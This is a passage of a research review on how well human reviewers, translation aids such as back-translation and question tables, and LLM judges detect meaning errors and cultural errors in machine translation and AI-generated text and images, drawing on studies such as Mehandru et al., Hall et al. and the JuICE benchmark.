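Here N is the number of judgments, and cᵢ is the person's confidence in judgment i, from 1 to 5. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the judgment is right and −1 if it is wrong. A judgment made with full confidence adds 1 to the sum if it is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong, while a wrong judgment with a confidence of 2 subtracts 0.4. The final scores were 0.239 for highlights, 0.353 for explanations, 0.388 for back-translation and 0.488 for question tables. For unsafe translations without an aid, the score was 0.024.

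Anyone who is right more than half the time can raise her score on this measure just by becoming more confident about everything. Someone who gets 12 of 20 judgments right scores 0.08 if her confidence is always 2, and 0.2 if it is always 5. A higher score can therefore mean better judgment, more confidence, or both, so the plain accuracies are easier to interpret.

Half of the translations in the study were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see. If only 5 in 100 were unsafe, a reviewer who used question tables and performed as the participants did would hold back about 18 translations, of which 14 would be fine. She would send the other 82, including one or two unsafe ones. The share of sent messages that are unsafe would fall from 5% to about 2%, which is a real gain if a bilingual can check the 18 she held back. If nobody can, she will soon learn that most of her alarms are false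 and may start to ignore them.

The aids also help only monolingual reviewers who read the source language. A reviewer who reads only the target language, such as a housing officer with a tenant's translated letter, can't use a back-translation because she can't read the language it is in. Ki and colleagues suggest that a question table could be adapted for her, but they did not test one. The museum visitors who didn't know Spanish also had only the translation to read, and they had no aid.

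### Physicians and discharge instructions

In an earlier experiment, *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared back-translation with quality estimation in a setting where mistakes could injure someone. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations by Google Translate, to 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would hand each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They judged all 28 without help, then again with either back-translations (35 physicians) or quality estimation (30 physicians). Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were.

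The quality estimation group saw one of three labels instead of a raw score: the meaning is consistent with the source, most of it survives, or the translation misses significant parts. Mehandru and colleagues based the labels on scores from a version of COMET that needs no reference translation. They set the cut-off points using 125 other sentences that a bilingual physician had assessed.

The labels improved the physicians' overall performance. Their confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 (apparently the same measure multiplied by 100), while the back-translation group's hardly changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. For the dangerous sentences, the result was reversed:

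| What the English sentence said | Clinical risk of the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Take two antibiotics on a set schedule | High | 94% | 53% |
| Resume two seizure medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

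The labels explain much of this. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk of harm. COMET's scores put two of these in the best category and only two in the worst, so the physicians often had reassuring advice about a dangerous sentence. A general quality score doesn't measure what an error would do to a patient, and one wrong word in a drug schedule may barely lower the score of an otherwise good sentence.

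Physicians who used back-translation were better at judging inadequate translations but worse at judging adequate ones, so their overall score hardly changed. When a back-translation looked odd, they could not tell whether the error was in the original translation or had been introduced by translating it back. Some of their success with dangerous sentences may therefore have come from general suspicion. That could be acceptable in a hospital, because rejecting a good translation takes up an interpreter's time, while approving a bad one may harm the patient.

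In Ki and colleagues' study, back-translation did raise overall accuracy. It is hard to say why the two studies' results differ, because the studies themselves differ in so many ways. The later study used Spanish, which shares many words with English, and its unsafe translations mostly had one deliberate error in an otherwise good sentence. The 2023 software is also out of date. In both studies, though, people caught more of the bad translations when they could compare two English texts than when quality estimation software judged the translation for them.

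Back-translation can also reassure people without good reason. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people wrote to a hotel in a language they did not know. Seeing back-translations made them much more confident in their messages but did not improve the translations.

### Rubber duckies

Victoria Livingstone once checked translations between English and Spanish with a colleague from Mexico City. In an essay quoted in *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025), she describes a US television notice about water pollution that began, "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", over a picture of thousands of swirling yellow ducks. Her colleague pointed out that the rubber duckie is an iconic toy in the United States, and found the literal Spanish, *patito de hule*, a bizarre basis for an analogy. Livingstone believes they settled on *juguetes* ("toys").

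When Livingstone gave the sentence to ChatGPT in 2025, it produced the literal version, "Imagina la contaminación del agua como patitos de hule." The grammar and meaning are correct. Nobody seems to have tested the five aids on this sentence, but their probable results are easy to work out.

The back-translation would be "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", or something very close. A question table might include the question "What should the viewer imagine water pollution as?", and both answers would be "rubber duckies". Quality estimation software compares the meaning of the two texts, so it should give a high score and highlight nothing. A language model's explanation might do better, because it could mention that the toy means less in Mexico. But Ki and colleagues asked their model only to evaluate the quality of the translation, and it could reasonably respond that the sentence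 is accurate. A reviewer could instead ask a model how viewers in Mexico City would take the image, but LLM judges given such requests also miss problems.

The version that the Mexican colleague could accept would do worse with these aids. *Juguetes* comes back as "toys", so the back-translation would not mention ducks and the answers in the question table would no longer match. An English-speaking reviewer who followed the aids carefully would approve the bizarre sentence and send the better one back for correction.

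The example depends on one woman's reaction years ago, and other Mexican viewers might have found the ducks charming. It also involves a thick error, and her colleague needed to know both countries to explain it. Not all readers of English share the association. One of languagehat's commenters, who is not American, remembered hearing the phrase in person only as a reference to Ernie from *Sesame Street*.

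Livingstone's other example is a plain error of meaning. A client sent her a machine translation of "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan, and the Spanish meant "asthma of the hip". A back-translation that read "asthma of the hip" would have exposed the mistake, but the software could also have produced "hip asthma program", which looks so much like the original that a reviewer might have missed it.

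### Which cultural errors come back

Back-translation is good at revealing departures from the source but poor at revealing overly literal translations. If an English version drops, flattens or over-explains the Chinese saying about three cobblers, a Chinese reader will see the change in the back-translation. An English version that keeps the cobblers but loses the point will probably turn back into the original saying.

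Back-translation often loses distinctions in politeness. The Spanish *¿Cómo estás?* is familiar and *¿Cómo está usted?* is formal, but both become "How are you?" in English. An English-speaking reviewer cannot tell from the back-translation whether a clinic has addressed an elderly patient too familiarly. Back-translation also loses rhyme, so a Russian who used it to check the English version of the wolf's couplet could not tell whether the English still rhymed.

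Question tables can also check only what the source sentence states, because the questions come from that sentence. A US notice doesn't mention that its viewers grew up with rubber ducks, because its writers took that for granted, so the table would have no question about it.

If a model writes a story from scratch in Indonesian, an English translation would let an American editor read it, but she would still take the smell of jasmine as simply pleasant and miss what it suggests to Indonesian readers.

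### Fifty years of back-translated questionnaires

Survey researchers met these problems long before machine translation worked well. They need people in different countries to answer the same question, but those who design a survey often cannot read most of its versions. *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) made back-translation the standard remedy. In the basic procedure, one bilingual translates the questionnaire, another who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researcher compares the back-translation with the original. For Brislin's study, 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam translated or back-translated six essays across ten languages.

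Brislin saw from the start that two matching versions might not prove much, and gave three reasons:

- Translators may share a habit of exchanging two words that are not really equivalent. His example was "friend" and *amigo*.
- A skilled back-translator may make sense of a poor translation and repair it.
- The translation may keep the grammar of the source language. This makes it easy to translate back but useless for people who know only the target language.

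"Rubber duckie" and *patito de hule* are an example of the first reason. They name the same toy and are the obvious translations of each other, but they have different associations. The second reason conflicts with Ki and colleagues' expectation that a good MT system will seldom hide an error. A system that is very good at turning clumsy input into sensible English may hide more errors than a bad one, though the experiments with the aids did not measure this.

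Later researchers often adopted back-translation without heeding Brislin's warnings about it. Ozolins, Hale and colleagues, in *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, found that health researchers often adopt it uncritically. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, remarks that people tend to forget that Brislin also described its shortcomings. Dept co-founded a company that works on survey translation, so he has a commercial interest, but independent evidence supports him.

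Behr's *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017) used back-translation records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Behr had additional people repeat the comparison between the original and back-translated questions, and they were inconsistent about which flaws they found. She then had native speakers check the translations directly, which showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many problems.

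Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each outcome from the German version:

| Original English | Back-translation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Charities, with "campaigning" as an example of their work | "Election campaigning" | A real error, and the back-translation revealed it |
| "Downhearted and depressed" | "Low and depressed" | A real error that stayed hidden: the German word was *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a passing mood |
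| "A club, society or an association" | "An association, a collective or a federation" | A false alarm |

*Depressiv* and "depressed" are another pair that translators swap without thinking. Someone who feels low after a bad week might say yes to the English question and no to the German one. This is an error of meaning, but it depends on connotation, as many thick errors do.

Behr later compared back-translation with team translation, in which several translators each produce a version and then resolve the differences together in the target language. Both methods started from English–German translations with 29 known problems. Back-translation left 22 of them in place, while team translation left none. The study was small and covered one language pair, and the remaining problems had a limited effect on survey answers. When the researchers put 15 of the questions to respondents in both versions,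 the answers differed significantly for five, and the researchers could clearly attribute only one of those differences to a remaining error. But a survey can tolerate a slightly odd question if the average answer hardly changes, whereas an error in a leaflet can mislead an individual patient even if most readers understand it.

For Behr and Hanke, the most important feature of team translation is that people assess the target text itself, in its own language. Brislin also recommended checks that do this, such as asking randomly chosen respondents what they meant by their answers. If their explanations are strange, they have not understood the question as intended, however well it translates back. He also passed on advice to avoid metaphors and colloquialisms in any text meant for translation, and described "decentering", in which researchers change the source as well as the translation when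 something will not carry over.

Livingstone's notice broke the rule about metaphors in its first sentence. Decentering would have meant changing the American version too, or finding an image that worked for both audiences. Brislin's questioning would have involved showing the Spanish version to a few of its intended viewers and asking why they thought the ducks were there. A producer who speaks only English could do this through an interpreter, and would learn more about how viewers understood the ducks than she could from any of the five aids.

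## What do outsiders miss when language is no barrier?

The Spanish version of the rubber-duck notice was correct, so a reviewer fluent in both languages could still have approved it. To find out how much a reviewer's background matters, researchers have to remove language from the comparison. They can use pictures, or texts in a language that everyone in the study reads, and compare the judgments of people who live in a place with those of people who do not.

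These studies deal with culture rather than errors of meaning, unlike most of the translation experiments. But few of these studies give the same items to both insiders and outsiders, and the study most relevant to the question uses images.

### The same pictures in three regions

Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Each picture showed a bag, a car, a cooking pot, a dog, a plate of food or a storefront. Some were real photographs from the three regions, and the rest came from two image generators given prompts such as "car in Africa". Each picture had one annotator per region. The tasks were in English, which all the annotators spoke fluently. After quality checks, 20 annotators remained in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia.

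The most relevant task covered 6,600 pictures. Annotators saw one picture at a time and ticked every region they felt the object could be from, then did the same for the background. For a generated "car in Africa", an annotator in Nigeria was an insider, while those in Italy and Thailand were outsiders.

With real photographs, insiders recognized the object and the background as belonging to their region more often than outsiders did. The overall result for generated pictures was mixed, but the examples of disagreement follow a pattern:

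| Picture | Who more often accepted it as representative of the region |
|---|---|
| A real bag without a regional pattern | Insiders |
| A generated car or dog on a street that could be anywhere | Insiders |
| A generated cooking pot of a very simple kind, for Southeast Asia | Outsiders |
| A generated plate of saucy pasta, or of meat and potatoes, for Europe | Outsiders |
| A generated rural scene with rudimentary infrastructure, for Africa or Southeast Asia | Outsiders |

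The plates of pasta show that outsiders simplify richer countries too. But Hall and colleagues picked these pictures to illustrate disagreements, so the pictures are better evidence of what people disagreed about than of how often they disagreed.

In a survey afterwards, 23 annotators explained how they had decided. Annotators in all three regions mentioned common stereotypes. One in Southeast Asia looked for European places that were "classy or elegant", and one in Europe expected African houses that "were not developed" and tools that were "rudimental". Others relied on experience ("I'm familiar with European environments so I compare it to them"), and one sometimes searched Google for similar pictures, which can introduce the web's biases.

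Some disagreements were more basic and concerned whether an image showed the object at all. Annotators in Southeast Asia said that certain generated "storefronts in Southeast Asia" did not show a storefront, while outsiders accepted them. The same happened with some generated images of African cooking pots. Insiders are not a perfect standard, because they also disagreed about whether some real photographs from their own region showed a cooking pot.

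The study has other limits. Its image generators are several years old, so current ones may well produce fewer of these pictures, although how people judge them has probably changed less. The regions are also very broad, so an Egyptian counted as an insider for a picture of South Africa, and a Romanian for one of Spain. Each picture had only one annotator per region, so a difference between two regions may just be a difference between two people.

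The question that annotators answered also matters. Simple cooking pots do exist in Southeast Asia, so an outsider who ticked that region was not making a factual mistake. It becomes a problem when a generator draws nearly every Southeast Asian pot that way. Many stereotypes are errors only when they recur across many outputs, so someone who reviews one picture or story at a time has little chance of seeing them.

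### When the reviewer shares the model's mistake

An outsider often judges an output against a picture of the place from films, news or holiday photographs. If the model has learned a similar picture, its stereotypes will look right to her and its more ordinary outputs may look wrong, which is worse than missing errors at random.

Suppose a model writes 100 descriptions of African cities. Residents would object to 20 of them as stereotyped and find the other 80 fine. A reviewer who knows nothing about these cities and flags one description in five at random will, on average, flag 4 of the bad ones and 16 of the good ones. Of the 80 she approves, 16 are bad, which is the same 20% as before her review.

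Suppose another reviewer thinks she knows what an African city looks like. She flags only 2 of the 20 stereotyped descriptions, but also flags 16 good ones because their supermarkets and office blocks "could be anywhere". Of the 82 descriptions she approves, 18 (22%) are stereotyped. If a writer then adds dust and market stalls to the 16 good ones to satisfy her, 34 of the 100 descriptions will be stereotyped. These numbers are invented, and Hall and colleagues did not measure such rates, but their examples show outsiders accepting the exaggerated picture and hesitating over the ordinary one.

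Adding more outsiders may not help, because a second reader can catch errors the first one missed only if the two miss different things. Two people who learned about Lagos from the same films will tend to approve the same descriptions, and their agreement will look like evidence that the descriptions are accurate.

Software can make the same mistake. Hall and colleagues tested an automatic score that measures how closely a picture matches the name of a region. The score could be 2 to 5 points higher for generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, many of them strongly stereotyped, than for generated pictures of Europe or for real photographs. An outsider who checked her judgment against the score would often find that the two matched.

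### What people from South Asia noticed

An annotation shows that someone rejected a picture but seldom why. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked 36 people with close knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh to discuss AI images at length. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields, and ten took part because of their lived experience. In two 90-minute focus groups, they talked about good and bad portrayals of their cultures and examined images that four generators had made from prompts based on their suggestions. They described three kinds of failure:

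- **The generator does not recognize the subject.** *Heer Ranjha* is a love story about a couple from rural Punjab. The images left out Heer, the woman, and showed a man whom one Pakistani participant took for a stereotypical North Indian monarch.
- **A dominant culture replaces a smaller one.** Images of Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text. Images of the country's Liberation War showed men in turbans, who looked to one participant more like Indian soldiers than Bangladeshi ones.
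- **A cliché stands for the whole place.** "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws. A Pakistani participant would have liked to see the city's markets, old frescoes and woodwork.

An outsider could catch the first two by looking up the story, the script or the uniform. The Peshawar picture is harder to catch, because such streets exist and an outsider who expects to see one has no reason to look anything up. One Indian participant said the generated images of South Asia felt like "tourist's photos".

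Standard ratings probably wouldn't reveal the problem either. In their later paper on "thick evaluations", Qadri and colleagues write that researchers usually assess cultural images by comparing them with reference pictures, counting skin tones, or asking anonymous crowdworkers to score them on fixed scales. These methods are suitable for checking whether a picture shows the right tower, but much less so for detecting that something is absent, that a sari comes from the wrong region, or that a scene gives the wrong impression.

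The participants in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India gave many examples that depend on knowing how people behave. One Indian participant objected to a picture of boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, because nobody goes boating there. The same participant remembered a mother and grandmother who covered their heads, but no longer saw women in Punjab do this, even in villages. A participant from Kashmir explained that pictures of women in hijab might count as diversity elsewhere. Muslims are the majority in Kashmir, so a more diverse set would include Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions. A reviewer in London or New York could easily approve the pictures of women in hijab as inclusive.

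Participants in both studies doubted that outsiders would notice such things, and some doubted their own judgment. A Pakistani participant admitted having a biased view of Africa and said, "I will evaluate accordingly." In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded from workshops about AI images that members of a culture must be the ones to evaluate how images represent it. So they built the last part of their study around their own cultures, with other members of those cultures as additional evaluators.

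These are insiders' predictions about outsiders, and none of the three studies tested them by showing outsiders the same images. The predictions are plausible, and the examples from Hall and colleagues support them, but they give little indication of how much outsiders miss.

Being an insider is also a matter of degree. In the 2023 focus groups, a Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) described in detail how the images reduced Dalit life to dirt and hardship, but participants from other castes did not. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants kept noticing that "South Asian" pictures looked Indian, while the Indian groups raised this less forcefully. So an upper-caste reviewer in Delhi may be an insider when she reviews a story set in her own street but still be an outsider to a Dalit household a mile away.

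### The same text, read in different countries

The closest comparison for text uses social media posts written by people rather than AI. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected 1,580 posts in English. Five people in each of five English-speaking countries labelled every post as hateful or not, and the majority decided the country's label. All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Among pairs of countries, Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%.

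People within one country disagree about hate speech too, so for comparison, Lee and colleagues randomly regrouped the annotations from all five countries 100,000 times. On average, pairs of countries agreed clearly less than pairs of random groups. Countries with more distant cultural norms also tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66), although this is based on only ten pairs of countries.

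Some of the posts that divided countries depended on local knowledge. The South African majority judged a racist joke about Harlem, a historically Black district of New York, not hateful, while majorities in the other four countries labelled it hateful. The American and Singaporean majorities judged a post containing a slur for Aboriginal Australians not hateful, while the Australian majority labelled it hateful. These annotators lived in English-speaking countries and could answer "I don't know", but only about 3% to 7% of the original annotations used that option. Some people who judged these posts not hateful may have understood them and found them mild, but others probably didn't realise they were missing anything.

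Outsiders were sometimes stricter. Australians and Britons labelled a complaint about Malays hateful, while Singaporeans did not. The outsiders were not necessarily wrong, because Malays are a minority in Singapore and a majority of five Singaporean annotators may include no Malays. Similarly, in *Multi3Hate* (2024), annotators in China labelled about 63% of memes hateful, while those in the United States labelled about 51% hateful. Both studies measure differences in judgment, not the share of real errors that outsiders catch.

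*SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups' judgments of text generated by language models. The models produced pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "Italian, gangsters". For each pair, three people living in the region concerned and three people in North America who identified with a group from that region said whether it was a common stereotype, not whether it was true.

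| Pair | Raters in the region who knew it as a stereotype | Raters in North America who did |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, gangsters | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japanese, greedy | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Colombian, poor | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Nepalese, mountaineers | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Indian, smell bad | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For each region, at least a tenth of the stereotypes were common only among the raters in North America, and others only among those living in the region. Both groups had ties to the region, so Jha and colleagues did not test complete outsiders. But the comparison suggests that people may not know what others say about them abroad. For example, an editor in Mumbai might approve a joke about spices in a text for American readers, while an Indian in Chicago would reject it because she has heard the insult it alludes to.

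### Readers mark only the gaps they notice

In *Reading between the Lines*, Saha, Pandey and colleagues (2025) gave 57 English book reviews from Goodreads to 50 people (22 in Mexico, 20 in the United States and 8 in India). The books came from Ethiopia, India and the United States. Readers marked every passage that they did not understand or found unfamiliar, and GPT-4o sorted the marks into cultural and other difficulties. Two human experts checked a sample and mostly accepted its sorting.

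In 83% of the reviews, at least one reader marked a cultural difficulty. The share would probably be lower for ordinary reviews, because the researchers chose ones in which another model had already found at least one item likely to be unfamiliar. The figure also combines the marks of everyone who read a review. Only 33% of individual readings included a cultural difficulty, and in 51% the reader marked nothing.

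Background made a difference, but a smaller one than might be expected:

| Readers | Readings with a cultural difficulty: books from their own country | Readings with a cultural difficulty: books from the other country |
|---|---|---|
| India | 34% | 48% (United States) |
| United States | 33% | 41% (India) |

Indian readers often marked the names Al Gore and Hemingway. Americans and Mexicans had trouble with "topper from engineering institute", an Indian expression for a student with top marks. These are easy to look up once a reader knows she does not understand them.

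But the study could count only the gaps that readers noticed. An American who reads that a street smelled of jasmine understands every word, so she has nothing to mark. Readers in all three countries found reviews of Ethiopian books the easiest, although none lived in Ethiopia. The reviewers may have written with foreign readers in mind, or the readers may have known too little about Ethiopia to realize what they were missing.

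People from the same country agreed only slightly about which passages were culturally difficult. This partly reflects noisy data, but it also suggests that gaps in knowledge vary a lot from person to person. If so, asking several outsiders what they don't understand will reveal more gaps than asking one. Asking several outsiders whether something seems authentic may add much less, because stereotypes are more widely shared than gaps in knowledge.

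Saha and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what readers would find difficult. It found about 65% of the cultural passages that readers had marked, and about half of the passages it marked matched theirs. Newer models would probably do better, but a tool of this kind explains references that a reader might not know, so it would not normally flag a stereotype that feels familiar to her.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) shows why familiar details are a poor sign of quality in AI-written text. In the study, 19 members of five African communities, including the Hausa of northern Nigeria and the Luo of western Kenya, judged 199 illustrated AI-generated stories about living with diabetes. Most of the stories were in English, and those for one community in Mozambique were in Portuguese. The evaluators marked the words and parts of pictures that made each story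 feel right or wrong, then discussed their reasons in groups.

A story could contain local names, foods and places and still fail if these details did not suit the situation, the speaker or the pictures. Ochieng and colleagues list eight ways in which stories went wrong, including omission, stereotyping, and "forced insertion" of cultural details where they did not belong. An outsider may well count a forced detail in the story's favour, because she would look for local dishes or greetings as evidence of authenticity. The researchers warn that a form of address or an item of clothing may seem plausible to outsiders, but they did not test this with a group of outsiders.

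### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given outsiders AI texts with known cultural errors and reported how many they found. Hate speech labels, stereotype ratings and marks on book reviews are substitutes for that number.

Researchers could measure what outsiders miss by combining an existing benchmark with an existing study design. *JuICE* contains thousands of errors that native speakers have confirmed, but all 44 of its annotators had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the recall and precision of in-group and out-group annotators in recognizing 28 emotions in people's posts. A similar experiment could give *JuICE*'s texts, without the errors marked, to fluent readers who have never lived in Indonesia or Bangladesh. It would have to count thin and thick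 errors separately and include some stereotypes, since an average could hide the errors that outsiders tend to approve. It should also let some readers search the web, because many real reviewers can.

### What outsiders can contribute

Many cultural errors do not need a native to confirm them. About three in five of the errors in *JuICE* are not thick, so a careful outsider who knows the language and has good reference works could in principle check most of the benchmark.

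Some research projects already rely on annotators to look up details of cultures they don't know. *ExCAM* told such annotators to check its planted errors online and showed them the correct original for comparison. A reviewer of a new AI text has no such original and doesn't know which sentence to look up. In *Culture In a Frame* (2025), a benchmark based on comics, five annotators from Asian countries checked unfamiliar cultural elements on Wikipedia. Its instructions treat a Japanese katana as an error in any country except Japan. This rule would catch a careless mixture of cultures, but it would also wrongly flag a katana on the wall of a martial arts school in Brazil.

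Written rules have the same weakness when they describe behaviour. *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024) advises readers that Japanese people seldom hug, especially at work, and that Russians do not typically smile at strangers in photographs. It also warns that spotting such mistakes takes knowledge of the culture. These rules give an outsider something to check, but they replace a vague stereotype with a precise one, and if she applies them strictly, she will reject a real photograph of a smiling Russian.

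Outsiders can also notice things that insiders take for granted. An Indian editor may see nothing unclear about "topper", and a resident of Mumbai may not recognize an insult that circulates in North America. This matters most when a text about one culture is meant for readers in another, because those readers are outsiders too. If a museum in Jakarta publishes a guide for American visitors, an Indonesian should check whether the guide is true to life, and an American can point out what she doesn't understand.

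Hall and colleagues recommend collecting judgments from both groups, because the differences between them can reveal stereotypes. For a reviewer, the four possible combinations suggest different next steps:

| Outsider | Insider | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | No obvious problem | Publish |
| Accepts | Objects | A stereotype, or a thick error that only the insider can see | Follow the insider's correction |
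| Objects | Accepts | Ordinary local life that the outsider does not recognize, or something the insider takes for granted | Ask the outsider what is unclear; add context for foreign readers if necessary |
| Objects | Objects | An error of fact or an obvious mismatch | Correct it |

Without the insider, the first two rows look the same. Hall and colleagues admit that some organizations may not be able to afford several judgments for every item. An organization that can pay an insider to check only a few texts should include some that its own staff find especially authentic, as well as those they find strange, because a shared stereotype is most likely to have gone unnoticed in the texts that seem authentic.

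## Do reviewers from the culture find every error, and can an AI judge find the rest?

An organization that pays an insider to check a text usually assumes that anything she doesn't mark is fine. The best test of that assumption so far is *JuICE*, the benchmark of errors in AI writing. Native speakers and language models searched the same texts for errors. A model that looks for errors in another model's output, or scores it, is called an LLM judge. The native speakers then checked one another's findings and the models'. The evidence covers cultural and linguistic errors, not translation errors.

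### Two people, two models and the same texts

For each of four countries, the researchers gave three models the same 40 prompts for stories and creative ideas, plus requests for how-to advice about local customs. The models answered in English for the United States, and in both English and the country's main language for the other three countries. This produced 150 texts for each of seven combinations of country and language, or 1,050 in total, each up to about 400 words long. Another model then removed grammatical mistakes so that they would not take up most of the reviewers' attention.

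For each text, two of the 44 native speakers worked independently, highlighting whatever seemed wrong, explaining why, and rating how serious it was. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also marked errors and gave reasons. In the next round, each person checked the other's marks, and both checked the models'. The researchers kept a mark only if everyone who checked it agreed, and they counted 7,470 errors after merging duplicates.

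An appendix shows how many errors each side marked per text, and how often native speakers accepted them:

| Texts | Marked by people | Marked by Gemini 3 Pro | Marked by GPT-5.1 | Accepted: people's marks | Accepted: Gemini's | Accepted: GPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2.44 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| South Korea, Korean | 1.93 | 4.90 | 3.13 | 79% | 91% | 92% |
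| South Korea, English | 2.02 | 4.80 | 2.49 | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.78 | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| Indonesia, English | 2.02 | 4.38 | 2.29 | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 2.92 | 9.47 | 6.57 | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Bangladesh, English | 1.00 | 4.99 | 2.91 | 73% | 88% | 87% |

The gap is largest for the Bengali texts, where people marked 2.92 errors per text and Gemini marked 9.47. Native speakers accepted about 91% of Gemini's errors, or more than eight per text. Two people who each marked 2.92 errors would have found fewer than six between them, even with no overlap. Reviewers from the culture therefore miss some errors that they accept as errors once Gemini has marked them.

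The gap was much smaller for texts in Indonesian, and Americans marked more errors than either model did. One reason may be that the Bengali texts still had many obvious language mistakes, which made up about 60% of what people marked there. The researchers suggest that these may distract readers from subtler cultural mistakes. Readers may also tire and stop marking every error, since each mark requires a written explanation.

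People and models also found different kinds of errors. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors found by people, 39.1% of those found by Gemini and 24.0% of those found by GPT-5.1. So the models found many errors that people missed, but mostly of the kinds that a reference book would have helped to catch.

### Recognizing an error, or accepting a suggestion

The more favourable of two interpretations of the 91% is that recognizing an error is easier than finding it. Most people have overlooked a misspelling in their own writing that was obvious once somebody pointed it out. On this interpretation, the native speakers knew enough to judge nearly all of Gemini's marks and had missed the errors while reading.

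The other possible explanation is that the reviewers relied too much on the model. It gave a reason for each of its marks, and a reader with no strong opinion may find it easier to agree than to argue. The English speakers who judged Spanish translations with the help of a model's explanation were often misled by it, but they could not read Spanish. Native speakers can check a suggestion against their own knowledge, so they should be harder to mislead, except perhaps when judging whether a scene feels slightly odd.

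In all seven settings, native speakers accepted the models' marks more often than each other's. This fits both readings. The models marked more thin errors, such as misspellings, which people seldom dispute. In the American texts, where about 70% of the errors that people found were thick, people accepted only 64% of their colleagues' marks. But the same pattern could appear if the models wrote more persuasive explanations than students who had already annotated dozens of texts.

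For grammar and checkable facts, recognition is the more likely explanation. For thick errors the answer is less clear, and the acceptance rates do not separate the two kinds of error. An experiment could settle this by adding false marks with equally polished explanations and counting how many of them the native speakers accept. Until somebody runs it, a publisher can have the insider read the text before she sees the model's marks, as the annotators did here. Otherwise, nobody can tell what she would have noticed herself.

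### Estimating what everyone missed

Two independent readings also make it possible to estimate how many errors both readers missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Sari finds 10 real errors in a set of texts and Budi finds 8, of which 4 are also on Sari's list. Sari found 4 of Budi's 8, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If her 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. In general, if the two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors and share m of them, the estimated total is

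N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In this example, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 errors. Sari and Budi found 14 different errors between them (10 + 8 − 4), so they missed about 6.

The formula assumes that an error Sari finds is no easier or harder for Budi to find than any other. This assumption fails when the reviewers share blind spots. Suppose both are students from Jakarta, and the texts also contain 10 errors about village funerals that neither could recognize. The counts would still be 10, 8 and 4, and the estimate would still be 20, but there would be 30 errors, 16 of them unseen. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever some errors are more obvious than others. Both reviewers find the obvious ones, so their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. With two similar reviewers, the result is best treated as a minimum.

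Pairing a person with an AI judge may lead to the opposite mistake. If the person mostly finds thick errors and the model mostly finds thin ones, their lists will overlap little, and the formula will overestimate the number of errors that both could have found. It will still leave out errors that neither can detect.

The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. If Sari and Budi had shared 3 errors, it would have been about 27, and if they had shared 5, 16. With no shared errors, the formula gives no answer. False alarms inflate the estimate, because two people seldom raise the same one. If 2 of Budi's 8 marks were wrong, the estimate would fall from 20 to 15. A publisher would therefore need to confirm the marks first and pool the results from many texts.

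### How AI judges scored

The researchers then tested ten other models as judges against the 7,470 errors. They scored each one with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge cannot score well by flagging everything. With a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, the ordinary average is 0.6, but F1 is 0.33.

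A scoring program also has to determine when a judge has found the same error as a person. It divides the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked, and counts a match if the result is more than 0.2. For example, the native speakers marked the nine words "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace" in the jasmine sentence. A judge that marks only the last three of those words gets 3/9, or 0.33, which is a match. A judge that marks only "jasmine" gets 1/9, or 0.11, and misses, even if its explanation is perfect. Marking a whole 60-word paragraph gives 9/60, or 0.15, and also misses. The researchers chose 0.2 because it agreed best with another model's comparison of the reasons given, but the agreement was not perfect, so some matches and misses are wrong.

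| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
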